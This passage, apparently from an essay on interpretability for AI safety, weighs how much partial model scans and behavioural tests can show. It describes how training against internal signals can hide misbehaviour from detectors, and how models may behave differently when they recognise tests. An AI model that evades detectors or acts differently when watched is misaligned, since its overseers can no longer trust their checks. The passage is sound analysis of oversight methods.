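Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. These figures suggest that the features found cover at most about 3% of the model's concepts. The table assumes that $p = 10\%$ and $d = 90\%$.

| Share of the model examined | Probability of danger after finding nothing |
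|---|---|
| 3% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 1.1% |

Partial understanding of a model is much better at showing that it is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If researchers have examined only 3% of a model, finding nothing dangerous barely changes the probability that the model contains a dangerous mechanism. Finding such a mechanism would be strong evidence of danger, however little of the model they had examined.

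The calculation may be too pessimistic because a dangerous behaviour probably involves many features. If it involves 50, spread at random, a search covering 3% of the model has a $1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78\%$ chance of including at least one. If researchers would recognise the danger from any one of them 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that the model has the behaviour from 10% to about 3%. But a feature may look harmless on its own. A feature for a user's trust, for example, could be part of honest advice or manipulation.

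It may also be too optimistic, because the parts that researchers have examined are not a random sample. In the experiments on artificial data described earlier, several kinds of sparse autoencoder recovered mostly common features, but a dangerous mechanism might be active only rarely. Current methods may also be unable to detect some of what a network contains. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

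The same formula applies to behavioural tests, with $c$ as the share of relevant situations that they cover. Testers cannot try every situation either, so low coverage is a reason to doubt clean results from both methods. The danger is greater if people treat an internal scan as more conclusive than it is. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

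### Training on internal signals

If an internal signal shows that a model is misbehaving, developers could train the model to reduce that signal. As with the probes described earlier, this may remove the signal without stopping the misbehaviour, so a weak signal would no longer be good evidence that the model is behaving well.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 models misbehave, and a detector flags nine of them with no false alarms. If developers discard those nine, the share of models that misbehave falls from 10% to about 1%, or one in 91. Running the detector again would not find the last one, because every remaining model has already passed it.

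Now suppose the developers train the nine flagged models until they pass, and this corrects five of them but only hides the problem in the other four. Training has cut the number of misbehaving models from ten to five, but all 100 models now pass the detector, so it can no longer identify the five that misbehave. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the developers have another test that they kept out of training.

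A commenter on Gao's post argues that pragmatic methods can become only so useful, because relying on any signal creates pressure to evade it. The commenter thinks that using a signal to compare training methods would weaken it more slowly than training on it directly, and that ambitious methods might withstand this pressure better because they would let developers correct the cause of a problem. The advantage of ambitious methods is still hypothetical, because none yet explains a large model well enough to allow such corrections.

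Some researchers think the possible benefits of using interpretability during training are worth pursuing. Goodfire's *Intentional design* says developers currently have a poor view of what a model is learning and little control over it, and proposes using interpretability to guide that learning. Preventative steering, described earlier, already uses internal directions during training, though it temporarily adds an unwanted trait instead of rewarding a low score. Amodei's plan to scan, retrain and scan again also creates some pressure to pass the scan, since developers would keep changing the model until the results looked good.

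### Results that people can act on

In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues called for interpretability research to produce useful results. They count research as actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and those decisions must serve a purpose outside interpretability, such as making a model safer. They rate research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well experiments show that the action works. A statement that a finding "could inform safety research" would rate low on both.

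They blame the lack of such results partly on incentives, because researchers can publish a new method without showing a use for it. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable. Access is another barrier, since most methods require a model's weights and activations, which developers of the most powerful models usually keep private.

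By this standard, the discovery of faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's language errors and Google's use of its probe research in Gemini are both successes. But an action can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Orgad and colleagues count ROME-style model editing among their well-validated examples, yet Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing hardly helps predict where such edits will succeed. A practical result should count as evidence for an explanation only if the result would have been unlikely without that explanation.

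Orgad and colleagues also argue that fully establishing that a model is aligned requires interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve. They may well be right, but interpretability might still be unable to establish alignment, and partial interpretability might not always be the best use of researchers' time.

### What else researchers could do

Researchers who work on interpretability have less time for other safety work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30–60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page gives 100–200 for attempts to reverse-engineer models. Some researchers appear in both lists, so the figures may overlap.

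Hendrycks and Hiscott want to reduce the resources spent on interpretability because of the field's record. A poor record is a good reason to stop repeating methods that have failed, but it is weaker evidence against new ones. Researchers are also not interchangeable, but Nanda and colleagues argue that people trained in interpretability have skills that transfer to other safety problems, so the choice is often which problem they should work on rather than whether to employ them.

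Behavioural testing is one of the main alternatives. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches based on what models do: fixed tests of known problems, observation of models during training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to compare them. This is some evidence that behavioural tests can remain useful when models recognise them, but they could still miss a model that would misbehave only in situations not yet observed.
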